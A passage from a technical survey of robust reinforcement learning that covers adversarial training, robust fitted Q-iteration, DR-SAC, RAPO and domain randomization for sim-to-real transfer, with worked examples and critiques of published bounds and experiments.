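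Each extra flip doubles the number of episodes needed, but the ORVIT bound grows only as a power of the horizon, so it can hold for all such problems only if its unstated constant grows exponentially with the horizon. A smaller radius only requires a longer chain. With σ = 0.1, a coin that lands on tails 91% of the time gives the same result after 145 flips.

He and colleagues also prove that exponentially hard cases exist for TV, KL and chi-squared sets. Excluding new outcomes does not prevent these cases, because many small increases in probability can make a very rare state common. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) extends online robust learning to several agents, and its regret bound includes the mismatch between training visits and worst-case visits.

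This would not be the first flawed result in the area. Lu et al. and He et al. each report an error in Dong et al.'s proof of an earlier regret bound for total variation (TV) sets. ORVIT may still be useful in practice. Ghosh et al. found that it had lower robust regret than both ORBIT and a standard non-robust learner on Frozen Lake and a gambling problem, averaged over ten runs.

### When the states don't fit in a table

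All these methods count visits to individual states, which is impossible when there are too many states to list. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, replace the table of values with a class of functions, such as neural networks of a given size. They make three main assumptions in exchange:

- The worst kernels lead only to outcomes that are possible in training. This is automatic for chi-squared and KL sets, but TV sets need an additional condition.
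- Applying the robust Bellman update to any function in the class gives another function in the class.
- A second class of functions can approximate the dual variables, the extra numbers that replace the search over kernels.

The number of samples then depends on the robust Bellman–Eluder dimension instead of the number of states. This dimension is roughly the number of times that data from a new policy can reveal an error that all the earlier data missed. The coin-flip example also conflicts with this result, because its worst kernel never leaves the training support and its few states fit in a table.

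Ghosh and colleagues trained agents on the standard version of CartPole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They then tested the agents with poles from a quarter to twice the normal length. The robust agent stayed near the maximum return of 500, while the best non-robust agent scored between about 330 and 480. They used only three random seeds, and they chose the radius and another setting separately for each type of change.

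Worst-case training may not have caused this improvement. CartPole's dynamics are deterministic, and a fallen pole earns no further reward. An exact TV update with that fail state is therefore the same as an ordinary update with discount factor γ(1 − σ). With γ = 0.99 and the chosen radius σ = 0.5, the effective horizon is about two steps, which seems too short to explain better balancing.

### Learning from a fixed log

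Theorists measure how well a fixed dataset covers a policy's behaviour by dividing, for each state-action pair, the pair's share of the policy's time by its share of the dataset. If a pair takes up 1% of the policy's time but only 0.01% of the dataset, the ratio is 100, and the dataset has to be about 100 times as large as one that matched the policy's behaviour.

In ordinary offline learning, the log only needs to cover what a good policy does in the environment that produced it. Learning a robust policy requires wider coverage. Suppose a controller kept the puck near the centre, so only 0.1% of its log comes from near the edge. The best policy for the same table also stays near the centre, so the ratio of its visits to the log's is close to 1. On a more slippery table within the uncertainty set, the same policy might spend 10% of its time near the edge, a ratio of 100. Its robust value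 depends on how well it acts there, but the log contains little information about that.

A fail state reduces the coverage needed. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (Panaganti, Xu and colleagues, 2022) assumes one, and requires the training data to cover whatever any policy would visit, but only in the nominal environment. The paper introduced the fail state to simplify computation. The dual formula for total variation (TV) sets contains the lowest value of any state, which is hard to find when there are too many states to list, and a fail state fixes it at zero.

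He and colleagues show that the fail state also reduces what the log must contain. Under a total variation uncertainty set, the worst-case kernel can increase only the probability of moving to the fail state, relative to the nominal environment. A log that covers the states visited in the nominal environment therefore also covers those visited in the worst case, except the fail state, where no decision matters.

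Jose Blanchet and colleagues developed a method in 2023 that doesn't need a fail state. The log has to cover only the best robust policy, but under every kernel in the uncertainty set. The method is called double pessimism because it takes two minimums, one over the nominal kernels compatible with the log and one over the uncertainty set around each of them. It chooses the policy whose worst return across all these sets is highest.

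The table below applies this idea to single actions that either succeed or fail. The deduction for missing data uses the 95% Hoeffding radius from the section on choosing σ, and the deduction for mismatch uses a TV radius of 0.1.

| Action | Tries in the log | Observed success rate | After deduction for missing data | After deduction for mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 500 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
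| Rarely tried | 5 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Never tried | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

If the learner applied only the deduction for mismatch, it would prefer the rarely tried action, by 0.90 to 0.80, based on five successes. More data shrink the other deduction but not the one for mismatch. Lu and colleagues calculate that double pessimism needs about C′ × H⁴S²A/ε² samples, where C′ measures how well the log covers the best robust policy.

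### Checking for missing coverage

An engineer should first check whether the simulator can start an episode in any chosen state. If it can, the easiest remedy is often to begin some of the training episodes with the puck in a corner, near the edge or already moving.

A second check is to run the final policy under both the nominal kernel and the approximate worst-case kernel from robust value iteration, and count how often each state occurs. Dividing a state's worst-case frequency by its nominal frequency estimates He and colleagues' ratio for that policy. If a state never appears in n independent nominal episodes, its probability of appearing in an episode is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For example, if 10,000 nominal episodes never reach the corner and the worst-case kernel leads there in 10% of episodes, the ratio is at least about 333, with the same confidence.

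A high ratio matters only if decisions in the rare states affect the result. The engineer can check this by calculating the robust value twice, once with every rarely visited state valued at zero and once with each at its highest possible value. In the two-state example, the bad state could be worth anything from 0 to 1 after the first step, so the robust value would lie between 2.71 and 2.81. If the two results are close, the missing data hardly matter. If they are far apart, the engineer needs data from those states, which more episodes from the usual start may never provide.

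For continuous states, the distance to the nearest training state can replace the number of visits, if it is a sensible measure of similarity. None of these calculations can detect a state that the model leaves out, such as a fall when the simulated table has no edge. The engineer therefore also needs to list things that have gone wrong on the real machine and check that each appears in the training data.

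## Training neural-network policies against an adversary

Robust value iteration works through a table of states, which is impossible when states are continuous positions and speeds. A neural network can replace the table, but the algorithm still has to find the worst kernel for the current policy. One approach trains a second network to make the policy fail. Another keeps the dual formula and trains a network to output the extra number in it.

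### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) treats modelling errors as extra forces. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, for example, a sliding foot slows down as if something were pushing against it. The method therefore trains a second agent, the adversary, to apply forces to the simulated robot. The adversary's reward is the negative of the policy's reward, and a limit on its force corresponds to the radius σ.

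Training alternates between the two agents:

1. Freeze the adversary. Run episodes in which both agents act, and update the policy for a set number of rounds.
2. Freeze the policy. Run more episodes, and update the adversary for a set number of rounds.
3. Repeat until neither improves.

Each update is ordinary reinforcement learning, so the method needs no table, no dual formula and no explicit transition kernel.

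Pinto and colleagues used five tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator: balancing a pole on a cart and moving four simple robots forward. The adversary pushed the pole, the swimmer's centre, the one-legged hopper's foot, both of the walker's feet, or the half-cheetah's torso and feet. The forces it learned made physical sense. For example, when the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to go even faster to stay under it.

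Each method was used to train 50 policies per task. The table gives the returns of the best ones in the unchanged simulator, with no adversary.

| Task | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 1000 | 1000 |
| Half-cheetah | 5093 | 5444 |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | 3614 | 3590 |
| Walker | 5418 | 5854 |

Pinto and colleagues then changed the robots' mass and the friction, which had both been constant during training. The adversarially trained policies kept more of their return, and on the hopper and half-cheetah they did better for most combinations of mass and friction. The researchers published these results only as curves and heatmaps, and left out the swimmer because mass and friction hardly affected it.

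### What a force can stand in for

The adversary picks a force separately in each state, at the same time as the policy picks its action, so the force can't depend on that action. The transition kernels it can produce therefore form an s-rectangular set. In a deterministic simulator, a KL or chi-squared uncertainty set contains only the nominal transition, but a force can move the next state a short distance with certainty, which is closer to what a Wasserstein set allows.

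An adversary that applies forces can reproduce some simulator errors exactly. Suppose a motor with force F drives a machine of mass m₀ in the simulator and m in reality, and no other force acts on it. The adversary can reproduce the real motion by adding a force of F(m₀/m − 1). In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) let their adversary change each command by up to 25% of the maximum. When the motor runs at full force, this is enough to reproduce real masses from 0.8 to 1.33 times the simulated mass. Reproducing half the simulated mass would take an extra force equal to the motor's full force, which is four times the limit. Two of their three robots were tested with torso masses from 0.5 to 1.5 times normal, and they acknowledge that such an adversary probably can't reproduce most of their test conditions.

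What the adversary can imitate also depends on where its force acts. A push on the hopper's foot can't fully imitate a weak knee motor. Delays are even harder to imitate, because the adversary would have to cancel the current command and replay the previous one. This can take twice the motor's full force and requires access to the previous command.

The adversary can also apply forces that no fixed physical error would produce, such as a push that reverses every time the robot changes direction. A force limit can therefore be too small to cover a plausible error in mass and still allow disturbances worse than a plausible error in friction would cause.

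### How adversarial training fails

The policy gets a worst-case guarantee only if both agents reach the solution of their game, and alternating updates may never reach it. Vinitsky and colleagues give the example of a robot that walks east in a crosswind. In our numerical version, the wind's force y and the robot's counter-force x both lie between −1 and 1, and the robot loses (x + y)² points.

If y is always 1, the best response is x = −1, which loses nothing. The adversary's best response to that is y = −1, which makes the robot lose 4. The policy then switches to x = 1, the adversary returns to y = 1, and the cycle starts again. The robust choice is x = 0, which never loses more than 1, but alternating best responses never reach it.

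The adversary can hold the policy at x = 0 only by choosing between two steady winds at random. Adversary networks usually add Gaussian noise to a single output instead. Noise that changes at every step largely cancels out over an episode, unlike a steady wind.

| Failure | What the training curve looks like | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary too strong | The policy's return stays close to that of an untrained policy | Train again with a lower force limit |
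| Policy fitted to one adversary | A smooth rise to a high return | Test the policy against adversaries from other training runs |
| Cycling | The return swings up and down as the agents take turns, and the swings don't shrink | Test saved policies from different points against one fixed group of adversaries |
| Adversary too weak | The return is about the same as in training without an adversary | Freeze the policy and train new adversaries against it |

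Two of these failures produce good-looking training curves, so a high training return is not evidence of robustness. Vinitsky and colleagues choose their settings by testing on altered simulators instead.

A policy trained against a single adversary can fit too closely to that adversary. Vinitsky and colleagues found that such policies did well against their own adversaries but very badly against those from other training runs. They therefore trained several adversaries from different random starting points and drew one for each episode. Agents trained against three adversaries in this way held up against adversaries from other runs. In the crosswind example, a policy that meets y = 1 in half its episodes and y = −1 in the other half does best with x = 0.

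They also tested the agents on simulators with the friction of individual body parts set to a high or low value, in different combinations. The average returns over ten runs were as follows.

| Adversaries in training | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 472 | 5592 | 2908 |
| One | 913 | 5664 | 3206 |
| Three | 1598 | 6046 | 3272 |
| Five | 1565 | 6406 | 3203 |

Increasing the number of adversaries from one to three helped a lot on the hopper, a little on the half-cheetah and hardly at all on the four-legged ant. On the simpler hopper tests used to choose settings, training with a single adversary was slightly worse than training with none (1094 against 1182). Using more than three adversaries didn't improve the hopper results further, possibly because total training was fixed, so each adversary got less of it.

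Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, found a similar pattern in two simple games between agents. The larger the population of opponents in training, the longer a new opponent had to train before it could exploit the policy. The new opponent's training time is a useful measure for robots too, since it shows how hard someone has looked for a weakness.

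Liu and colleagues, whose comparison of strong and weak adversaries appears in the section on choosing a radius, also varied the adversary's strength during training. Their method raises the adversary's share of the action when its choice is closer to the policy's than the recent average, and lowers it when the choice is farther away. On most of the four simulated robots, the training curve stayed close to the ordinary algorithm's, while a fixed share lowered it. The adaptive share also produced more robust policies than a randomly drawn one.

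Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, restrain the adversary through its objective, which they change to

(total cost to the policy) / (total squared force).

Doubling the force now benefits the adversary only if it more than quadruples the cost. The policy has some cost even without any disturbance, so the adversary could make the unmodified ratio huge by applying almost no force. The training code limits this effect by adding 1 to each denominator. Lee and Lee note that the ratio gives no formal guarantee, because it is computed with one trained adversary instead of the worst possible one.

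They tested the method on a cart balancing a two-link pole, with 20 training runs per method. Under a constant sideways force of 4 units, their policies dropped the pole in 8% of episodes, compared with 54% to 100% for five other methods, including the 2017 one. At a force of 6, beyond the limit used in training, their policies dropped it in 78% of episodes, and their cost was only slightly lower than the 2017 method's.

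**Cycling and non-convergence.** *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) cites work showing that the 2017 method can be unstable even for linear systems with quadratic costs, the simplest standard problems in control. With neural networks, both agents may also stop improving at a point that is not the solution of the game.

On the simpler task of balancing a single pole, the adversary in Lee and Lee's version of the 2017 method seems to have made almost no difference. The method had a cost of 0.59 in the nominal simulator, against 0.61 for ordinary training. The costs were 28.5 and 28.8 under a strong constant push, and 21.9 and 19.4 with the worst combination of masses. Either the adversary was weak or the ordinary policy already coped with forces within the adversary's limit.

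Lee and Lee also trained a policy under random forces with no learning adversary, a control that few papers include. On the two-link pole, this control was usually the best alternative to their method, and the two had statistically indistinguishable average costs across changes in mass. On the single pole, it had the highest cost of all seven methods when the masses changed. Random forces are therefore a low-compute baseline that any learned adversary should beat, but they are not a dependable substitute for one.

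### Robust fitted Q-iteration

Training against a learned adversary accounts only for the attacks the adversary finds. The dual formula instead gives the lowest average over the whole uncertainty set, using nominal samples and one extra number for each state-action pair. Continuous states require infinitely many of these numbers, so the methods below train a network to produce them.

Robust fitted Q-iteration, which Panaganti and colleagues introduced in 2022, learns from a fixed dataset. Its objective is the best robust value under a TV set, for problems with a fail state. One network estimates Q(s, a), another supplies the dual variable g(s, a), and V(s′) is the largest Q-value in the next state. Each round has two steps:

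1. Hold Q fixed and train g to minimize the average of max(g − V(s′), 0) − (1 − σ)g over the dataset.
2. Train a new Q to predict r + γ[(1 − σ)g − max(g − V(s′), 0)].

The first step makes g a quantile, the level that the next state's value stays at or below with probability 1 − σ. For action A in the two-action example, with σ = 0.15, g is 10. The bracket in the second step then has an average of 0.85 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 7.5, the same worst-case value as before.

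Panaganti and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse the learned policy can perform than the best robust policy. The proof assumes that the data has the coverage described in the last section, that the networks can represent the functions they need to, and that each training step finds the exact minimum. In practice, gradient descent on a neural network rarely finds the exact minimum, and it is hard to check what the networks can represent.

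The bound is also far too loose to use. With γ = 0.99, σ = 0.1, perfect coverage and very small function classes (a logarithm of 10 in the formula), its sampling-error term falls below 1 only after about 5 × 10¹⁸ transitions.

The experiments changed the force applied to the cart in CartPole, replaced some of its actions with random ones, and changed the stiffness of the hopper's joints. Averaged over 20 runs, the robust policies lost less return on each robot than those from ordinary fitted Q-iteration and another non-robust algorithm. On CartPole, they did about as well as a "soft-robust" method that had trained on data from several simulators.

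These simulators are deterministic, so the exact update is ordinary learning with a lower discount factor, as in the CartPole experiment in the last section. A fair test of the uncertainty set would include an ordinary learner with that discount factor.

### Distributionally Robust Soft Actor-Critic

The same trick doesn't work for a KL set, because its dual formula contains the logarithm of an average over next states. To estimate that logarithm, the learner needs several next states from the same state and action. With only one, −λ log[exp(−V/λ)] equals V, so the estimate is no longer pessimistic. When states are continuous, a dataset almost never contains the same state twice.

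*DR-SAC* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) solves this by generating the missing samples. It trains a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to produce outcomes resembling its training data, to predict next states. The method, Distributionally Robust Soft Actor-Critic, is a robust version of soft actor-critic, which rewards a policy for choosing varied actions as well as for its return. It maximizes this combined reward under the worst kernel in a KL set.

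Each update has four steps:

1. Improve the autoencoder using logged transitions.
2. Generate several next states for each logged state and action.
3. Train a network to output the λ that maximizes the dual formula on these samples.
4. Update the value networks towards the resulting robust target, and then update the policy as in ordinary soft actor-critic.

Cui and colleagues prove that the exact procedure converges to the best robust policy when the number of actions is finite. The proof doesn't cover the practical version, which uses continuous actions, approximate networks and generated samples. They also bound the harm from a wrong transition model, but for γ = 0.99 and rewards up to 1, the bound contains a factor of at least e²⁰⁰.

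Small samples make the estimated worst case too optimistic. If the learner generates five next states for action A, there is a 59% chance that none of them is a failure. The estimate is then 10 for every radius, although the true worst case at σ = 0.0923 is 7.5.

The five test tasks were Pendulum, CartPole, LunarLander (landing a spacecraft), Reacher (a two-jointed arm) and HalfCheetah, each with a dataset of a million transitions. The results compare with ordinary soft actor-critic as follows:

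- When the pendulum's length changed by 20%, the robust policy's performance was 35% better.
- When the lander's engine power changed by 20%, the robust policy scored 240, and every other method scored below 180.
- When the engine power fell by 30%, the robust policy's score was 9.8 times as high.
- When the damping in the half-cheetah's back leg changed by up to 50%, the robust policy stayed above 6300, while the ordinary one fell below 5950.

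The ratio of 9.8 comes from a single setting and is easy to misread. LunarLander scores can be zero or negative, so the ratio becomes very large whenever the weaker policy scores just above zero. The half-cheetah gain of about 6% is more typical of a task where both policies still work.

Cui and colleagues also chose the radius for each task by comparing robustness at several values, which someone without a realistic test environment can't do. On three tasks they used the same number as the radius for robust fitted Q-iteration, although that method uses a TV set instead of a KL set. At 0.75, the value used for CartPole, the worst case in a KL set lowers action A's chance of success from 0.9 to 0.40, while the worst case in a TV set lowers it to 0.15. The older method was therefore trained for much more robustness than the new one it was compared with.

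The advantage in speed is clearer. Training took 4 minutes on CartPole, compared with 93 for robust fitted Q-iteration, and 36 minutes on LunarLander, compared with 238. On Pendulum, training a network to solve the dual took 4.7 minutes, while solving it exactly for every state and action took 260 minutes and gave about the same robustness.

It isn't obvious why the method works. Most of these simulators are deterministic, so the exact robust policy is the same as the ordinary one. Any pessimism must come from the spread of the autoencoder's samples, which reflects its prediction errors more than any plausible change in the physics.

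### Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization

*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) introduces RAPO, a method that uses a group of simulators with different masses, friction coefficients and other parameters. One KL-divergence limit in its objective controls how far the adversary can shift the probabilities of the next state, and another controls how far it can shift the weights of the simulators.

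Each round of training goes as follows:

1. Run episodes in the nominal simulator.
2. For each recorded state and action, draw several next states from the weighted group of simulators and estimate their values.
3. Use a network to propose 1/λ, and adjust the proposal by a numerical search until the shift in probabilities meets its limit.
4. Compute robust targets from the dual formula, and update the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that keeps each policy change small.
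5. Reweight the simulators in proportion to (original weight) × exp(−β × average value), with β set so that the weights meet the other limit.

For example, action A is worth 9.5 in eight of the ten equally likely simulators from the section on choosing a radius, 7.5 in the ninth and 6.5 in the tenth. Reweighting with β = 0.5 raises the worst simulator's weight from 10% to 29% and lowers the weighted average value from 9.0 to 8.3. The KL divergence from equal weights is 0.20. Training therefore concentrates on the simulators where the policy does worst but still uses the others.

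Since λ measures how fast the worst-case value falls as the radius grows, a network that predicts λ for each state also shows where a larger radius would lower that value most. Kim and Sreenath work with 1/λ, which they call a temperature. They prove that the gap between nominal and robust value grows at most with the square root of the KL limit, so quadrupling the limit at most doubles the bound on the gap.

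Training approximates this theory in several ways. A moderately wrong λ has little effect on the target, because the error in the target depends on the square of the error in λ. Sampling few next states again makes the target too optimistic. In the published algorithm, minimizing the network's loss also pushes the robust target down, but the dual formula requires the λ that maximizes it, so the numerical search has to correct the λ that the network outputs.

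Another problem is that the training episodes run in the nominal simulator, so the method lowers the value of risky transitions without taking the policy to the states they lead to. Kim and Sreenath's bound on the resulting error includes two terms that grow with the KL limits and don't shrink with more data. A force adversary has an advantage here because it pushes the robot into states that normal episodes rarely reach.

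In tests on a simulated walker, Kim and Sreenath scaled mass, inertia, friction and motor torque from 0.5 to 1.5 times their nominal values. RAPO did about as well as PPO near the nominal values and better than all four alternatives far from them. Removing either the learned λ or the reweighting reduced robustness, and removing both reduced it most.

They also simulated a quadrotor drone that carries a weight on a cable. Training used weights up to 0.25 kg and cables up to 0.5 m. The harder test used a 0.5 kg weight, a 1 m cable and disturbances up to twice as large as in training. The errors below are in centimetres and exclude flights that crashed.

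| Training method | Error in training conditions | Error in harder test | Crashes in harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 | 18.2 | 40% |
| PPO with domain randomization | 7.8 | 14.6 | 12% |
| EPOpt (worst fraction of randomized simulators) | 9.1 | 13.9 | 16% |
| Robust adversarial reinforcement learning | 8.4 | 15.2 | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 | 9.4 | 0% |

The lower error is impressive, especially because RAPO's average includes every flight, while the other methods' averages leave out their worst ones. The crash rates are less certain. Kim and Sreenath say they come from 20 episodes, but 20 episodes can't produce rates of 12% or 16%. Even with no crashes in 20 flights, the true rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

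### Adversarial models for fixed datasets

With a fixed dataset, an adversary can also alter a learned model of the environment. In 2022 Marc Rigter and colleagues proposed RAMBO, which trains a transition model both to fit the logged data and to give the current policy a low return. The model has to stay close to the data where the log has many transitions, but where there are few it can predict transitions that lead to low returns, which discourages the policy from going there.

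This protects against missing data but not against a real environment that differs from the logged one. DR-SAC allows for changed dynamics, but it relies on its autoencoder even where the log contains almost nothing. Someone with a sparse log from a different environment needs to guard against both problems, as in the double pessimism of the last section.

### Choosing a method

| Available data | Main mismatch | A sensible first choice |
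|---|---|---|
| A simulator that accepts outside forces | Pushes, contacts or wind that vary during an episode | Three or so adversaries with a modest force limit |
| A simulator with adjustable physics | Constant errors in mass, friction or motor strength | Domain randomization, then RAPO's reweighting if some settings remain weak |
| A simulator with adjustable timing | Delays | Recent commands added to the state, and randomized delays |
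| A log from a noisy environment with permanent failures | More frequent failures, including ones absent from the log | Robust fitted Q-iteration |
| A log from a noisy environment, with continuous actions | Known outcomes at different frequencies | DR-SAC |
| A log with large gaps | Missing data | An adversarial learned model |

In a deterministic simulator, forces or varied physical parameters are better than a TV or KL set around each transition, because the designer can say which real errors they represent. Two simple baselines are also worth running before any of these methods. One is ordinary training with random forces, and the other is ordinary training with a lower discount factor. If either does as well on the altered simulators, the adversary isn't worth the extra tuning.

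## Training across many randomized simulators

When the simulator's physics are adjustable and its main errors are constant but unknown, domain randomization is the usual first method to try. It needs no adversary and no radius, only a range for each uncertain parameter:

1. List the parameters that the simulator may have wrong, such as the puck's mass, the table's friction and the motor's delay.
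2. Calibrate the simulator as well as possible, then set a range or a probability distribution around each calibrated value.
3. At the start of every episode, draw a new value for each parameter and keep it until the episode ends.
4. Train one policy for the highest average return over all the draws, without telling it the drawn values.

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) cites early successes of this approach. A quadrotor drone learned to fly from rendered images alone, and a robot hand learned to manipulate real objects after training with randomized friction and appearance.

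Worst-case training maximizes the lowest return instead of the average. Randomization avoids the extra caution that rectangular uncertainty sets cause, because each simulated table has a single friction coefficient. But the designer has to supply a probability distribution over simulators, and the policy may perform poorly in simulators that are rare under that distribution.

### EPOpt: training on the worst share of simulators

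A compromise is to train only on the simulators where the policy currently does worst. In each round of *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016), the algorithm draws 240 simulators, runs one episode in each, and updates the policy using only the fraction ε of episodes with the lowest returns.

The objective is approximately the conditional value at risk over simulators. With ε = 1, the method is ordinary domain randomization, and as ε shrinks, it approaches worst-case training. With ε = 0.1, only 24 of the 240 episodes contribute to an update. Using a small ε from the start of training made learning unstable, because an untrained policy also needs to learn from successful episodes. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore started with ε = 1 and lowered it later, halfway through training in one set of experiments.

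They drew the hopper's parameters from these distributions, cut off at the ends of each range.

| Parameter | Range | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torso mass | 3 to 9 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Joint inertia | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Joint damping | 1 to 4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Ground friction | 1.5 to 2.5 | 2 | 0.25 |

Policies trained at a single torso mass of 3, 6 or 9 fell over when the mass was even slightly different. A policy trained with randomized mass and ε = 0.1 hopped well at every mass tested, with almost no loss of return. When all four parameters varied, the policy trained with ε = 0.1 handled a wider range of masses and friction coefficients than those trained at the mean values or with ε = 1.

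Lowering ε reduced the variation in returns and slightly reduced the average. Some settings remained difficult even at ε = 0.05, where the median return was 2939 but the 5th percentile was 1662. All these tests were in simulation.

### Why memory helps

In a latent MDP, one MDP is drawn at random from a set at the start of each episode, and the policy must act without being told which. Chen and colleagues point out that domain randomization is this problem, with the simulators as the MDPs. Each simulator alone has an optimal policy that uses only the current state, but the best policy for the whole set generally needs the history, because past transitions reveal which simulator is running.

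The two-button machine from the section on worst-case problems shows how much memory can matter. Only one button leads to a reward of 1, and the wiring determines which. Suppose each episode uses one of the two wirings with equal probability and lasts 100 steps, enough for 50 presses.

| Policy | Average return |
|---|---|
| Knows the wiring | 50 |
| Remembers where the first press led | 49.5 |
| Uses only the current state | 25 |

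The policy with memory loses half a point once, while the policy without memory loses half a point at every press. More training can't help the policy without memory. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) proves this for any two environments that require different actions in the same state. If the wrong action loses at least δ in each environment, a policy without memory loses at least δ/2 at that state in one of them, however much data it has.

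Engineers often give a policy memory with a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next. Han and Feng instead train an encoder, a network that turns a batch of transitions into a short description of the environment for the policy to use.

Some tasks don't need memory. The EPOpt policies had none, yet one of them worked across a threefold range of torso masses. To find out whether memory could help, an engineer can train a second policy that receives the simulator's true parameters as input. If this policy and the memoryless one are both well trained and achieve about the same return, adding memory would help little.

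### How the gap grows with the horizon

Chen and colleagues bound the sim-to-real gap of the policy with the highest average return over the simulators. They assume that training finds this policy exactly, that the real environment is one of the simulators, and that no state takes long to recover from. Specifically, for any two states in any simulator, some policy can get from one to the other in at most D steps on average, where D is called the diameter.

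The table leaves out constants and, in the middle column, logarithms.

| Set of simulators | Bound on the gap | Growth with the horizon H |
|---|---|---|
| M simulators, clearly separated | DM³/δ⁴ | log³ H |
| M simulators, possibly very similar | D√(M³H) | √H, up to logarithms |
| Infinitely many, varying smoothly | D√(KH)/ν + Lε | √H, up to logarithms |

**Separated simulators.** This case assumes that any two simulators have at least one state–action pair where the absolute differences between their next-state probabilities sum to at least δ (this sum is twice the TV distance). A policy can then visit the informative pairs, rule out the wrong simulators and act optimally from then on. Almost all of the loss comes from this identification phase, so a longer episode hardly increases it. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) tightened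 the bound on the loss from log³ H to log H growth in the episode length H.

If two simulators are almost the same, the policy may never distinguish them, but confusing them loses little reward. Suppose the wrong choice loses x per step and takes about 1/x² steps to detect. In an episode of 10,000 steps, a loss of 0.1 per step is detected after about 100 steps, for a total of about 10. A loss of 0.001 per step is never detected and also adds up to 10. The worst case is in between, at 0.01 per step, where detection takes the whole episode and the total is 100, the square root of the episode length H. Chen and colleagues also prove that every policy trained without real data has a gap of at least order √(DMH) on some set of simulators, at least for large sets and long horizons.

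When a parameter such as friction varies continuously, the set of simulators is infinite and the chance of drawing exactly the real value is zero. The bound therefore depends on ν, the probability of drawing a simulator within distance ε of the real environment. L measures how fast the policy's value changes with that distance, and K measures the complexity of the set. Suppose a simulator is close enough only if every parameter differs from its true value by at most 5% of its range. With uniform draws, ν is about 0.1 for one parameter, 0.0001 for four and 10⁻¹⁰ for ten. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) also criticizes uniform randomization because it almost never produces an accurate simulator when there are many parameters.

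The dependence on M and ν comes from maximizing an average. Suppose some policy loses at most C in each of M simulators, so at most MC in total. The policy with the best average also loses at most MC in total, but all of its loss may fall on the simulator that matches the real environment, so its gap there can be as large as MC.

Hu and colleagues avoid this factor by minimizing the worst-case regret, the largest gap in any simulator. The resulting policy has a gap of at most C in every simulator. For linear systems with quadratic costs and noisy observations, they prove that its gap grows as √H, ignoring logarithmic factors. Like Chen and colleagues, they assume that the real environment is in the set and that training solves its optimization problem exactly. Their result doesn't cover training for the highest worst-case return, which can produce a policy with large regret.

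These bounds are mainly useful for showing how the gap grows. They are too loose to give a useful guarantee for the puck-pushing arm, whose pushes last 12.5 seconds. With D = 10 and M = 10, the second bound falls below H only when an episode has more than 100,000 steps, which would take the arm about three and a half hours at eight decisions a second. With δ = 0.1, the first bound is 100 million before its constants and logarithms are included.

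### When the conditions fail

**A state is hard to recover from.** Chen and colleagues give an example that works like a row of doors. Behind one door, the agent earns 1 per step for the rest of the episode. Behind each of the others, it earns nothing and can't leave. The simulators differ only in which door is good, and the agent has to choose without knowing which simulator it is in. With ten doors, a horizon H of 100 and rewards starting at step 3, a random choice earns on average 0.9 × 98 ≈ 88 less than choosing the good door. The gap is of order H, and memory doesn't help because the agent finds out whether it chose well only after it can no longer switch.

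A puck that falls off the table also enters a state it can't leave, so the fail state that made online robust learning possible in the section on missing states breaks the guarantee here. The problem is less severe if the policy can identify the simulator before taking a risk, for example with a short test push in the middle of the table. Starting some training episodes near the edge doesn't give the policy that information at deployment.

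**The real environment is not one of the simulators.** Suppose the button machine has a third button, which is the good one, but the designer randomized only between wirings in which the first or second button is good. A policy with memory presses the first button, gets nothing, and switches to the second, as it learned to in training. When that fails too, the policy has a history that never occurred in training, so training has not determined what it does next. If it keeps pressing the second button, it earns nothing in 100 steps, when 50 was possible, so the gap is again of order H.

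A small mismatch does less harm. Fickinger and colleagues prove a version of the simulation lemma that also covers policies with memory. So if some simulator in the set is within a TV distance Δ of the real environment at every state and action, the policy's gap in the real environment is at most its gap in that simulator plus 2H²Δ, the same term as in the original lemma. Randomization therefore requires only that at least one simulator in the set be accurate, but the remaining error still compounds over the episode.

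**The real environment is in the set but too rare.** Chen and colleagues construct a case that meets both conditions and still has a gap of order H. It has 405 simulators, two actions and a horizon of 100. The first action always earns a reward of 0.5, while the second earns less than 0.25 in 404 simulators and 1 in the last. Trying the second action once loses more than 0.25 in each of the 404 simulators, which adds up to more than 101, and gains at most 50 in the last. The policy with the best average reward therefore never tries the second action, so it earns 50 less than the best possible policy if the last simulator is the real environment.

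EPOpt's focus on low returns would not help here, because the policy's return in the neglected simulator is much lower than it could be but still not low. Minimizing worst-case regret would help. If rewards are noiseless, a single trial of the second action shows which case applies and loses less than 0.5 in reward.

### Fitting the distribution to target data

If the real environment is likely to be rare under a hand-picked distribution, target data can show where to concentrate the draws. Offline domain randomization does this with a fixed log of real transitions, before policy training begins. Let ξ be the list of uncertain physical parameters. Fickinger and colleagues give ξ a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, and choose μ and Σ to maximize

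Σ over logged transitions of log E_ξ[P_ξ(s′ | s, a)],

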